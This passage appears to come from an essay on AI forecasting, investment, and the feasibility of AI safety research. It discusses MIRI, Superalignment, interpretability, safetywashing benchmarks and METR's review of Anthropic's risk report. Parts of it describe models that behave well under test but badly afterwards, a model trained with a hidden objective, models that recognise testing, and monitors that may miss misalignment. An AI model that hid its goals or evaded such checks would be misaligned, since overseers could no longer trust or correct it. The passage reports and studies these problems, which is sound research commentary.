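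Other collections give less one-sided results. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the anonymous website AI Forecast Ledger, tracks famous predictions. By September 2026, four of the five predictions it had settled were misses, including Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any person by the end of 2025 and Geoffrey Hinton's that it would make radiologists obsolete. The site picks the loudest claims, so it was likely to find exaggeration. Some of the misses were also wrong only about timing. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was wrong that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, but according to Narayanan, many companies have since passed that level.

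AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the median answers in a survey of forecasts for 2025 were about right on technical tests, too low on revenue and too high on public attention to AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted 2025 progress about as well as people who expected it later. Success at predicting next year's test scores has therefore not shown whose date for AGI to believe.

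People who dismissed AI as overhyped in 2025 were therefore mostly wrong about its capabilities over the next 18 months. The longer-range claims remain open. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, separates the direction AI is heading from how fast and how far it will go, and the evidence for the direction is much stronger.

### When share prices and capabilities part ways

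The technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5% on 5 November 2026, and an index of chipmakers' shares lost a quarter of its value over October and November. Investors worried about how companies would finance their data centres, whether the spending would pay off and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow construction. None of these worries was about whether the models worked. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared two weeks after the worst day.

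So much money now depends on AI that a fall in AI companies' shares can affect the whole economy. Dylan Patel, who runs the research firm SemiAnalysis, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that AI infrastructure accounted for most of America's economic growth at the end of 2025. He also said that about a third of the computing power coming online in 2026 was for OpenAI and Anthropic.

An investor can be right about a technology and still lose money on it. If a company spends $50 billion on chips that last five years, it has to earn $10 billion a year from them to recover their cost, and more to cover electricity and staff. If a rival sells an equally good model at half the price, the company may lose money even if its own model works well. Sarma and colleagues treat heavy investment as a useful signal because investors stand to lose if they misjudge. But investment reflects expected profits, and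 either AGI or profits could arrive without the other.

### What the money did to university research

The scaling argument made computing power the most important tool in the field, and universities could not afford it. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in *Science* in 2023 that companies built 96% of the largest AI models in 2021, up from 11% in 2010. About 70% of new AI PhDs went into industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. Companies offered higher salaries, and only they had the machines to test ideas at full scale.

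Industry has also affected which topics researchers study. In a 2020 study, Joel Klinger, Juan Mateos-Garcia and Konstantinos Stathoulopoulos found that AI research had stopped becoming more varied in the preceding years. Work involving companies was more influential than academic work but covered a narrower range of subjects. Researchers had good reason to concentrate on deep learning because it was producing the best results, and the study could not show how much of the narrowing came from industry money and how much from deep learning's success.

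Academics have adapted. In a 2023 paper addressed to "depressed AI academics", Julian Togelius and Georgios Yannakakis suggested working on small problems, reusing models that companies had already trained, or analysing models instead of building them. These suggestions are useful, but they leave companies to decide what to build next. Around 1970 the situation was reversed, as symbolic AI had the money and almost nobody still worked on training neural networks. If deep learning stalls before it reaches AGI, the field may again have few people ready with an alternative.

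## AI safety: judging whether the problem can be solved in time

AI safety researchers try to prevent advanced AI from causing serious harm. Much of their work concerns alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. Unlike the technologies in the earlier cases, alignment has a deadline, which depends on how quickly other people build AGI. If fusion takes another thirty years, the world gets its power stations late, but if alignment takes thirty years and AGI takes five, AGI will exist for 25 years before the methods for aligning it are ready.

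People in AI safety make two feasibility judgements and often conflate them. The first is whether anybody can align powerful AI before a company builds it, which depends on both how hard alignment is and how fast AI is improving. The second is whether a given research programme would succeed. Someone can think alignment is achievable and still believe that every current programme takes the wrong approach. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small Californian non-profit, has changed its mind on both questions.

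| Judgement | What it suggests doing | Who has held it |
|---|---|---|
| One programme has a good chance of working in time | Give it people and computing power | OpenAI in 2023 |
| The problem may be solvable, but nobody knows which programme will work | Fund several, including odd ones | Open Philanthropy in 2016 |
| Researchers are very unlikely to solve it in time | Seek an international halt to win more time | MIRI since 2023 |
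| People are not yet clever enough to solve it | Halt, and enhance human intelligence first | MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares |

Somebody can move down this table without learning anything new about alignment, just by coming to expect AGI sooner.

### MIRI's mathematics

Yudkowsky and two supporters founded the institute in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, because they assumed greater intelligence would bring better morals. By about 2003 he had decided this was wrong. The institute then spent a decade mainly explaining the danger and building a community around it. In 2013 it made technical research its main work, under the name Agent Foundations.

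The idea was to work out what reliable reasoning would look like before asking how to build a machine that does it. Ordinary probability theory, for example, assumes a reasoner who already knows every logical consequence of what they know. A real computer can't work out all these consequences, so it needs sensible odds for mathematical claims it has not had time to check. In 2016 MIRI's researchers found a method, called logical induction, that treats these odds as market prices. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is proved and nothing if it is refuted. The researchers proved that no reasonably fast trading program can exploit the method's prices for unlimited profit while risking only a limited loss. Suppose the statements say that various distant digits of π are sevens. If shares kept selling at 30 cents, a program could make unlimited profit by selling them, so the price has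 to settle near 10 cents unless some fast program can find a pattern in the digits. The method is far too slow for practical use.

That year Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, tried to find out whether such work was any good. MIRI chose five recent results, which four technical advisers and eight outside academics reviewed, although no outside academic saw one result that was still confidential. Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda. The reviewers mostly found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", and the advisers compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student without a supervisor might produce in one to three years. They also agreed strongly that the work was unlikely to help if transformative AI came within 20 years through deep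 learning, which is where the progress has come from so far.

MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably not be impressed without much longer discussions, whether or not it had made progress. If MIRI was right, the poor reviews were weak evidence against the research, and a funder had no practical way to check whether it was making progress.

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 after deciding against a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years. It was unsure of its judgement because MIRI had worked on the problem for years while few others did, and hardly anyone was clearly qualified to judge the results. It also wanted to reward MIRI for describing the alignment problem early and in detail. Paul Christiano, the adviser who had thought about the subject longest, was the most favourable. In the medical grant experiment that Boudreau and colleagues ran, by contrast, the experts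 closest to the subject were the harshest. Christiano may have understood the work better than the other advisers, or he may have been more attached to it because he had collaborated with MIRI.

A year later, Open Philanthropy made a much larger grant of $3.75 million over three years. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute general support 2017* (2017) explains that it did so largely because one outstanding machine learning researcher had reviewed logical induction very favourably. Most of its advisers' opinions still left it sceptical, but it now thought there was a "nontrivial chance" that the research would prove extremely valuable. That reasoning is defensible for a funder who can absorb losses, though it made several million dollars depend largely on one anonymous opinion. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* (2019) reports a further grant of $2.65 million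 over two years.

By then MIRI had moved its main effort to a search, begun in 2017, for new foundations for AI that would be easier to align and would not depend on training neural networks. It kept most of this work private. In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares, then its executive director, wrote that the project had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to continue. Agent Foundations was a separate programme and continued on a smaller scale, though people sometimes quote Soares's statement as a verdict on it.

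Soares didn't know whether the team had carried out the plan badly, the subject was too hard or the theory was wrong. Outsiders can't tell either, because they haven't seen most of the work. One reason he gave was that the project was moving too slowly for the time he thought remained. That reason would make little sense in fusion research, because a slow programme with a real chance of success in forty years is worth funding if nobody is in a hurry.

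### From research to a campaign

MIRI's 2024 strategy update, by its new chief executive Malo Bourgon, put policy and communications ahead of research. He wrote that the field was "very unlikely" to make progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction. GPT-4 and its predecessor had impressed some staff more than they expected, and in an autumn 2023 poll of most of MIRI's researchers, the median estimate was nine years until AGI. Although MIRI had become less hopeful about research, it was more hopeful about an international agreement because politicians and the public had taken the danger more seriously than it had predicted.

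*MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* (Duleba, 2024) gives MIRI's aim as convincing the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. Yudkowsky and Soares made the case to a general audience in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Lisa Thiergart, a colleague at MIRI, disagreed with the order of priorities. In a footnote to Bourgon's update, she argued that research was still MIRI's main strength, and that officials and AI companies needed better technical arguments more than the public needed philosophical ones.

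MIRI deserves some credit for saying plainly that its own programme had failed, which few of the organisations in the earlier cases did. But one programme's failure is weak evidence about the others. MIRI was already pessimistic about most other proposals before its own project failed, and said the failure had not changed that. Its view that most of the field works on topics unrelated to the core difficulties resembles Minsky and Papert's "intuitive judgement" about networks with several trainable layers, which was wrong even though they were able researchers. MIRI can reply that it is making the weaker claim that nobody will find a method in time, and that mistaken optimism could do far more damage here than mistaken pessimism.

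Support for slowing AI development no longer depends on sharing MIRI's pessimism. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both slowed some of their training to improve safety after a series of incidents. Several leaders and researchers in the industry had come to think the risk was urgent enough to justify slowing AI development soon. Most of them still work on alignment, so they evidently see extra time as a way to help that research, not replace it.

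### Superalignment: four years and a fifth of the computers

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by Jan Leike and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. The team aimed to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. OpenAI said it would devote 20% of the computing power it had already secured to this work.

The team planned to build an AI about as good at alignment research as a person, check that it was trustworthy, and then run it on a vast scale. One objection is that somebody would first need to align that AI. Leike argued that checking research is easier than doing it, so people could supervise a system that works faster than they do. This is plausible for a proof or a program with tests, but less so for a claim that a more powerful model is safe, because an error might not show up until somebody relied on the claim.

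The team's best-known experiment tested a small version of the problem. Collin Burns and colleagues took a weak model, about as capable as GPT-2, and used its often mistaken answers to train GPT-4. They wanted to know whether GPT-4 would copy the mistakes or use what it already knew to do better than its teacher. They measured the share of the gap it closed:

share recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

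The ceiling is what GPT-4 scores after training on correct answers. If the teacher scores 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the student gets 75%, the student has recovered half the gap between the teacher and the ceiling. With simple training, the student typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks, and training that also favoured GPT-4's own confident answers raised that share. But the student recovered only about a tenth of the gap when the task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. That task is closer to how companies train chatbots to behave well, so the result was scientifically encouraging but a discouraging sign of how well the approach would work in practice.

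OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, ten months after announcing it, when Sutskever and Leike left. Leike wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. *Fortune* reported that the company had repeatedly turned down the team's requests and never provided the promised fifth. The promise covered only computing power secured by mid-2023, so even if OpenAI had kept it, the team's share would have shrunk as the company's supply grew. If that supply tripled each year, the share would have fallen below 1% by mid-2026.

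The episode reveals more about OpenAI's promise than about the science. The company had made the promise to the public and its own staff, and nobody outside could hold it to the figure. The plan outlasted the team, and Leike moved to Anthropic to continue it. AI systems now do a good deal of the research at the leading companies, so an automated researcher seems much less far-fetched than it did in 2023. The main difficulty is still whether anyone can trust its conclusions about alignment.

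### Reading a network's internals

Interpretability researchers study the internal workings of neural networks as well as their outputs. This work could reveal problems that tests miss, such as a model that behaves well during testing but would behave badly afterwards.

In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues at OpenAI published *Zoom In*, a study of a network that classifies photographs. They traced a unit that detects cars and found that it drew on units that detect windows in the upper part of the picture and wheels in the lower part. They hoped researchers could understand a whole network this way, piece by piece, as an engineer might recover a program's source code from the finished software. That would have provided a very strong form of safety, because researchers could search the recovered program for deception.

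Many units turned out to respond to several unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers at Anthropic, which Olah had co-founded, proposed that networks store more concepts than they have units by giving each concept its own pattern across many units. To separate the patterns, they used a second, simpler network called a sparse autoencoder. If *x* is the list of the first network's unit activities at some moment, the autoencoder turns it into a much longer list *f*, then uses *f* to produce a copy of *x*. Engineers train it to make this quantity small:

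(error in the copy)² + λ × (sum of the entries in *f*)

None of the entries in *f* can be negative, so the second term pushes most of them to zero. The few that stay above zero should each stand for one concept. A larger λ makes the list easier to read and the copy less accurate.

In 2023 Anthropic's researchers separated 512 units of a tiny language model into about 4,000 features, many of which people could understand. The next year they extracted up to 34 million features from a commercial model, and when they turned up the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model mentioned the bridge in nearly every conversation. OpenAI's researchers built an autoencoder with 16 million features for GPT-4, but its reconstruction of the model's internal activity was incomplete. When they ran GPT-4 on that reconstruction, it performed like a model trained with about a tenth of the computing power. The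 autoencoder had left out information that GPT-4 used, and nobody could rule out that this included what a safety inspector would care about.

In April 2025, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published *The Urgency of Interpretability*, which set the company a goal of having interpretability "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He based the date more on need than on the pace of the research, because he thought extremely powerful AI might arrive in 2026 or 2027. The target was easier than reverse-engineering a whole network, but it was also vaguer, since he didn't list the problems or give a minimum detection rate.

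The month before, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had reported disappointing results with autoencoders. The researchers wanted to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including disguised requests of kinds the detector had not seen in training. They compared detectors built on autoencoder features with a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the original unit activities. The probe was simpler and did better, especially on the unfamiliar requests, and the team made autoencoders a lower priority. In December 2025 Neel Nanda, who leads the team, and his colleagues wrote that they had given up ambitious reverse engineering in favour of "pragmatic" work, which starts from a practical safety task and uses whatever method works best. Leo Gao of OpenAI published a defence of the ambitious goal the same month.

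The more modest goal has some support. In another 2025 experiment, Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and its training data succeeded, and the one without that access failed. But searching the training data helped a good deal, so the result doesn't show what interpretability could do alone. The experimenters also knew there was something to find.

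By autumn 2026 the field had not reached Amodei's goal, though his deadline has not passed. Cotra wrote in September that no settled methods existed for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes eight main claims to support its case for low risk from misalignment, on subjects such as the models' covert abilities, experience with earlier models and how well the company could catch harmful behaviour. None of them is that anyone has read a model's goals directly, though interpretability can contribute to the alignment tests behind one of them.

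### When a safety score measures ability

Failure in interpretability research was at least visible, because the probe performed better. Much safety research instead reports progress on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions, and a rising score may have little to do with safety. Richard Ren and colleagues studied this problem in *Safetywashing* (2024).

They collected the scores of many language models on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. They then gave each model a general capability score, using the weighted combination of test scores that best captured the differences between models. This combination accounted for about three-quarters of the variation. Finally, they ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and measured how closely each safety ranking matched the capability ranking, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse.

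Scores on many safety benchmarks were strongly correlated with general capability. The correlation was about 0.8 for both TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, and ETHICS, a test of moral judgement. A company could therefore raise both scores by building a bigger model and describe the result as safety progress. Tests of resistance to "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, showed little correlation with capability. More capable models did worse on a test of dangerous knowledge because they had more of that knowledge.

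The choice of formula can determine whether a benchmark measures calibration or mostly measures accuracy. Suppose one model is right 90% of the time and always reports 90% confidence, while another is right 60% of the time and always reports 60%. Both have zero calibration error because their stated confidence matches how often they are right. The Brier score, which averages the squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), gives 0.09 to the first and 0.24 to the second, where lower is better. Using the Brier score as a safety measure would therefore mostly reward the first model for knowing more.

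This is relabelling, but it need not be dishonest. Some safety problems do shrink as models improve, just as a self-driving car with better vision hits fewer things. Ren and colleagues argue that such problems will get attention anyway, so scarce safety money should go to the others. A low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good, since random scores would also have a correlation near zero.

Ren and others recommended that designers report each safety benchmark's correlation with capability, and in 2025 they followed this advice with MASK, a test that separates honesty from accuracy. It first asks a model neutral questions to find out what it believes, then pressures it to say something else, so a model that is merely mistaken doesn't count as lying. More capable models were more accurate but not more honest. Other researchers can copy this design, but reporting the correlation is voluntary,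 and a company whose score looks good has little reason to investigate why. By 2026, according to Cotra, it was also hard to tell whether a company's training had made its models safer or had only taught them to do well on alignment benchmarks.

### Few funders, and the price of disagreeing

For most of its history, the field has depended on a handful of donors. MIRI listed roughly $6.4 million in support for 2020. About two-thirds of it came from Open Philanthropy, which had earlier aimed to provide about half of MIRI's budget. In 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX became a second large source of funding for the field, and its Future Fund promised more than $100 million to various causes. FTX collapsed that November, and some researchers lost grants they had planned around.

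Influence in AI safety is as concentrated as funding. Olah and Amodei were among the four advisers who assessed MIRI in 2016, and both went on to help found Anthropic. METR, which now reviews Anthropic, separated from an organisation that Christiano founded, and Christiano recently joined OpenAI's board. Such overlap is natural in a field that began with a few dozen people, but a newcomer who disagrees with one prominent figure may find that the same person is also their reviewer, their employer and a friend of their funder.

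Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp gave the best-known account of what can happen to people who disagree. In December 2021 they published a paper arguing that the dominant approach to studying existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future) was narrow and undemocratic. The field shares many people and funders with AI safety. In an essay about the experience, Cremer wrote that the paper had gone through 28 versions and more than 20 reviewers, and that she and Kemp had lost friends, collaborators and mentors. Senior scholars had warned them privately that they could lose funding for criticising central figures, and some had tried to stop publication. Others had thanked them in private and asked them not to mention it.

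Nick Beckstead had led Open Philanthropy's 2016 review of MIRI and by then ran FTX's foundation. He replied that he would not hold the paper against them in any funding decision. William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism, the movement many of these funders come from, offered to pay for more criticism of the same kind. The next year, members of the movement held a contest with $100,000 in prizes for criticising it.

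Cremer and Kemp did not report any threats from funders, and they did not know whether the fear of losing grants was justified. Some reviewers also thought their paper lacked rigour, which is an ordinary reason to object. Their account is therefore weak evidence that funders retaliate, but much better evidence that people fear retaliation, which is enough to keep them quiet. A funder's reassurance helps less than one might expect, because applicants rarely learn why a grant was refused.

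Deference affects which research people choose as well as what they say. In 2022, people in the field disagreed about whether its growth was producing new ideas. Some saw a burst of new groups, while others thought most of these groups were working on agendas at least five years old. Recruits to a confusing subject need mentors, and mentors tend to teach their own approach. When only a few people can explain the problem, their view of what is feasible can spread through the field without anyone testing it again.

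In April 2022 Yudkowsky published an essay proposing that humanity try to "die with dignity", since he no longer expected it to survive. Such pessimism may drive some people out of technical research and bring others into politics, while optimism like that of the Superalignment project draws recruits to AI companies. Nobody seems to have measured either effect well. But if people who lose hope in alignment leave for advocacy, the remaining researchers will be more optimistic on average, even if nothing has changed in the research. A funder would then get a misleading answer by asking only technical researchers, or only campaigners, whether the problem can be solved in time.

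### The mistakes of nanotechnology and cryonics

Muehlhauser criticised the advocates of nanotechnology and cryonics for their early publicity and their scorn towards neighbouring sciences. He had run MIRI before he joined Open Philanthropy, so he knew how well the same criticisms could fit AI safety.

In the early years of AI safety, MIRI wrote for the public and helped host an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, for years before research became its main activity. In a 2016 assessment, Open Philanthropy criticized MIRI for often communicating in "idiosyncratic and undiplomatic ways". It thought this had made many mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of alignment, or afraid to work on it in case colleagues associated them with MIRI.

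Machine learning researchers did not shut the field out, though, partly because other people restated the problem in terms these researchers could use. In 2016 Amodei, Olah, Christiano and others published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which used examples such as a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because nobody told it not to. Anyone with a small simulated robot could start work on a problem like that, whereas Drexler had nothing comparable to offer chemists in 1992. Open Philanthropy also paid for fellowships and university research, which *New Report on Early Field Growth* (Muehlhauser, 2017) found had often worked in other young fields.

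The larger reason is probably that AI kept improving. Cryobiologists gained nothing by helping cryonics, but AI companies needed models that did what customers asked. Safety researchers had helped develop a method of training models on people's preferences between answers, and it became part of what made ChatGPT useful. Acceptance then brought a danger that nanotechnology's advocates had already faced. Once a field's name is useful to mainstream researchers and companies, they can fill the field with their own projects, as chemists did with "nanotechnology" and as Ren and colleagues feared companies would do with "safety".

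So the field repeated the early mistakes and mostly escaped the consequences. That makes Muehlhauser's explanation less convincing as a general rule, or at least suggests that rudeness matters less when people can see the technology arriving.

### METR's review of Anthropic

By 2026 the most important feasibility judgements in AI safety concerned particular models, and much of the evidence was inside companies. On 14 August Anthropic published a 186-page report on the risks from its models up to mid-July. It rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low" in its previous report, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary for security specialists. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) lists embarrassing episodes that Anthropic disclosed, including one in which unmonitored AI agents had access to sensitive resources.

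METR reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report in *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). On 20 October 2026, it published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, in which Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the new misalignment claim. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

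Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

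That last doubt matters a great deal, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being dangerously misaligned, and the company's tests then find nothing. If the tests would catch such a model 90% of the time, the chance falls to about 1%. If they would catch it only half the time, the chance falls to about 5%. Without knowing the catch rate, nobody can say how reassuring the clean result is. The rate is even harder to estimate when models can tell they are being tested, which Anthropic itself lists among the limitations of its argument.

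METR's reviewers saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, which led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers could learn that these examples existed but could not judge them. DARPA's quantum assessments leave outsiders in a similar position, except that DARPA runs its own programme and does not need a company's permission to publish.

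Gyges (2026), a critic of AI companies' safety claims, had already argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR could not be a real check on Anthropic. Gyges pointed out that METR had too few staff and that Anthropic could withdraw any authority METR had, and quoted METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. These are good reasons to want a regulator, but weaker reasons to dismiss the October review, which was harder on Anthropic's argument than a friendly reviewer needed to be.

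Access has since improved. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR staff would get nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk team, as Kanehiro Akinai (2026) reported in Nihon Jiji Shimbun. METR used extensive private data for two further publications on 5 November. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could therefore make a better-informed judgement, but others could not check it.

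In the other publication, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but added that those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research. METR had accepted the misalignment claim in October mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and that reason weakens as models become more capable.
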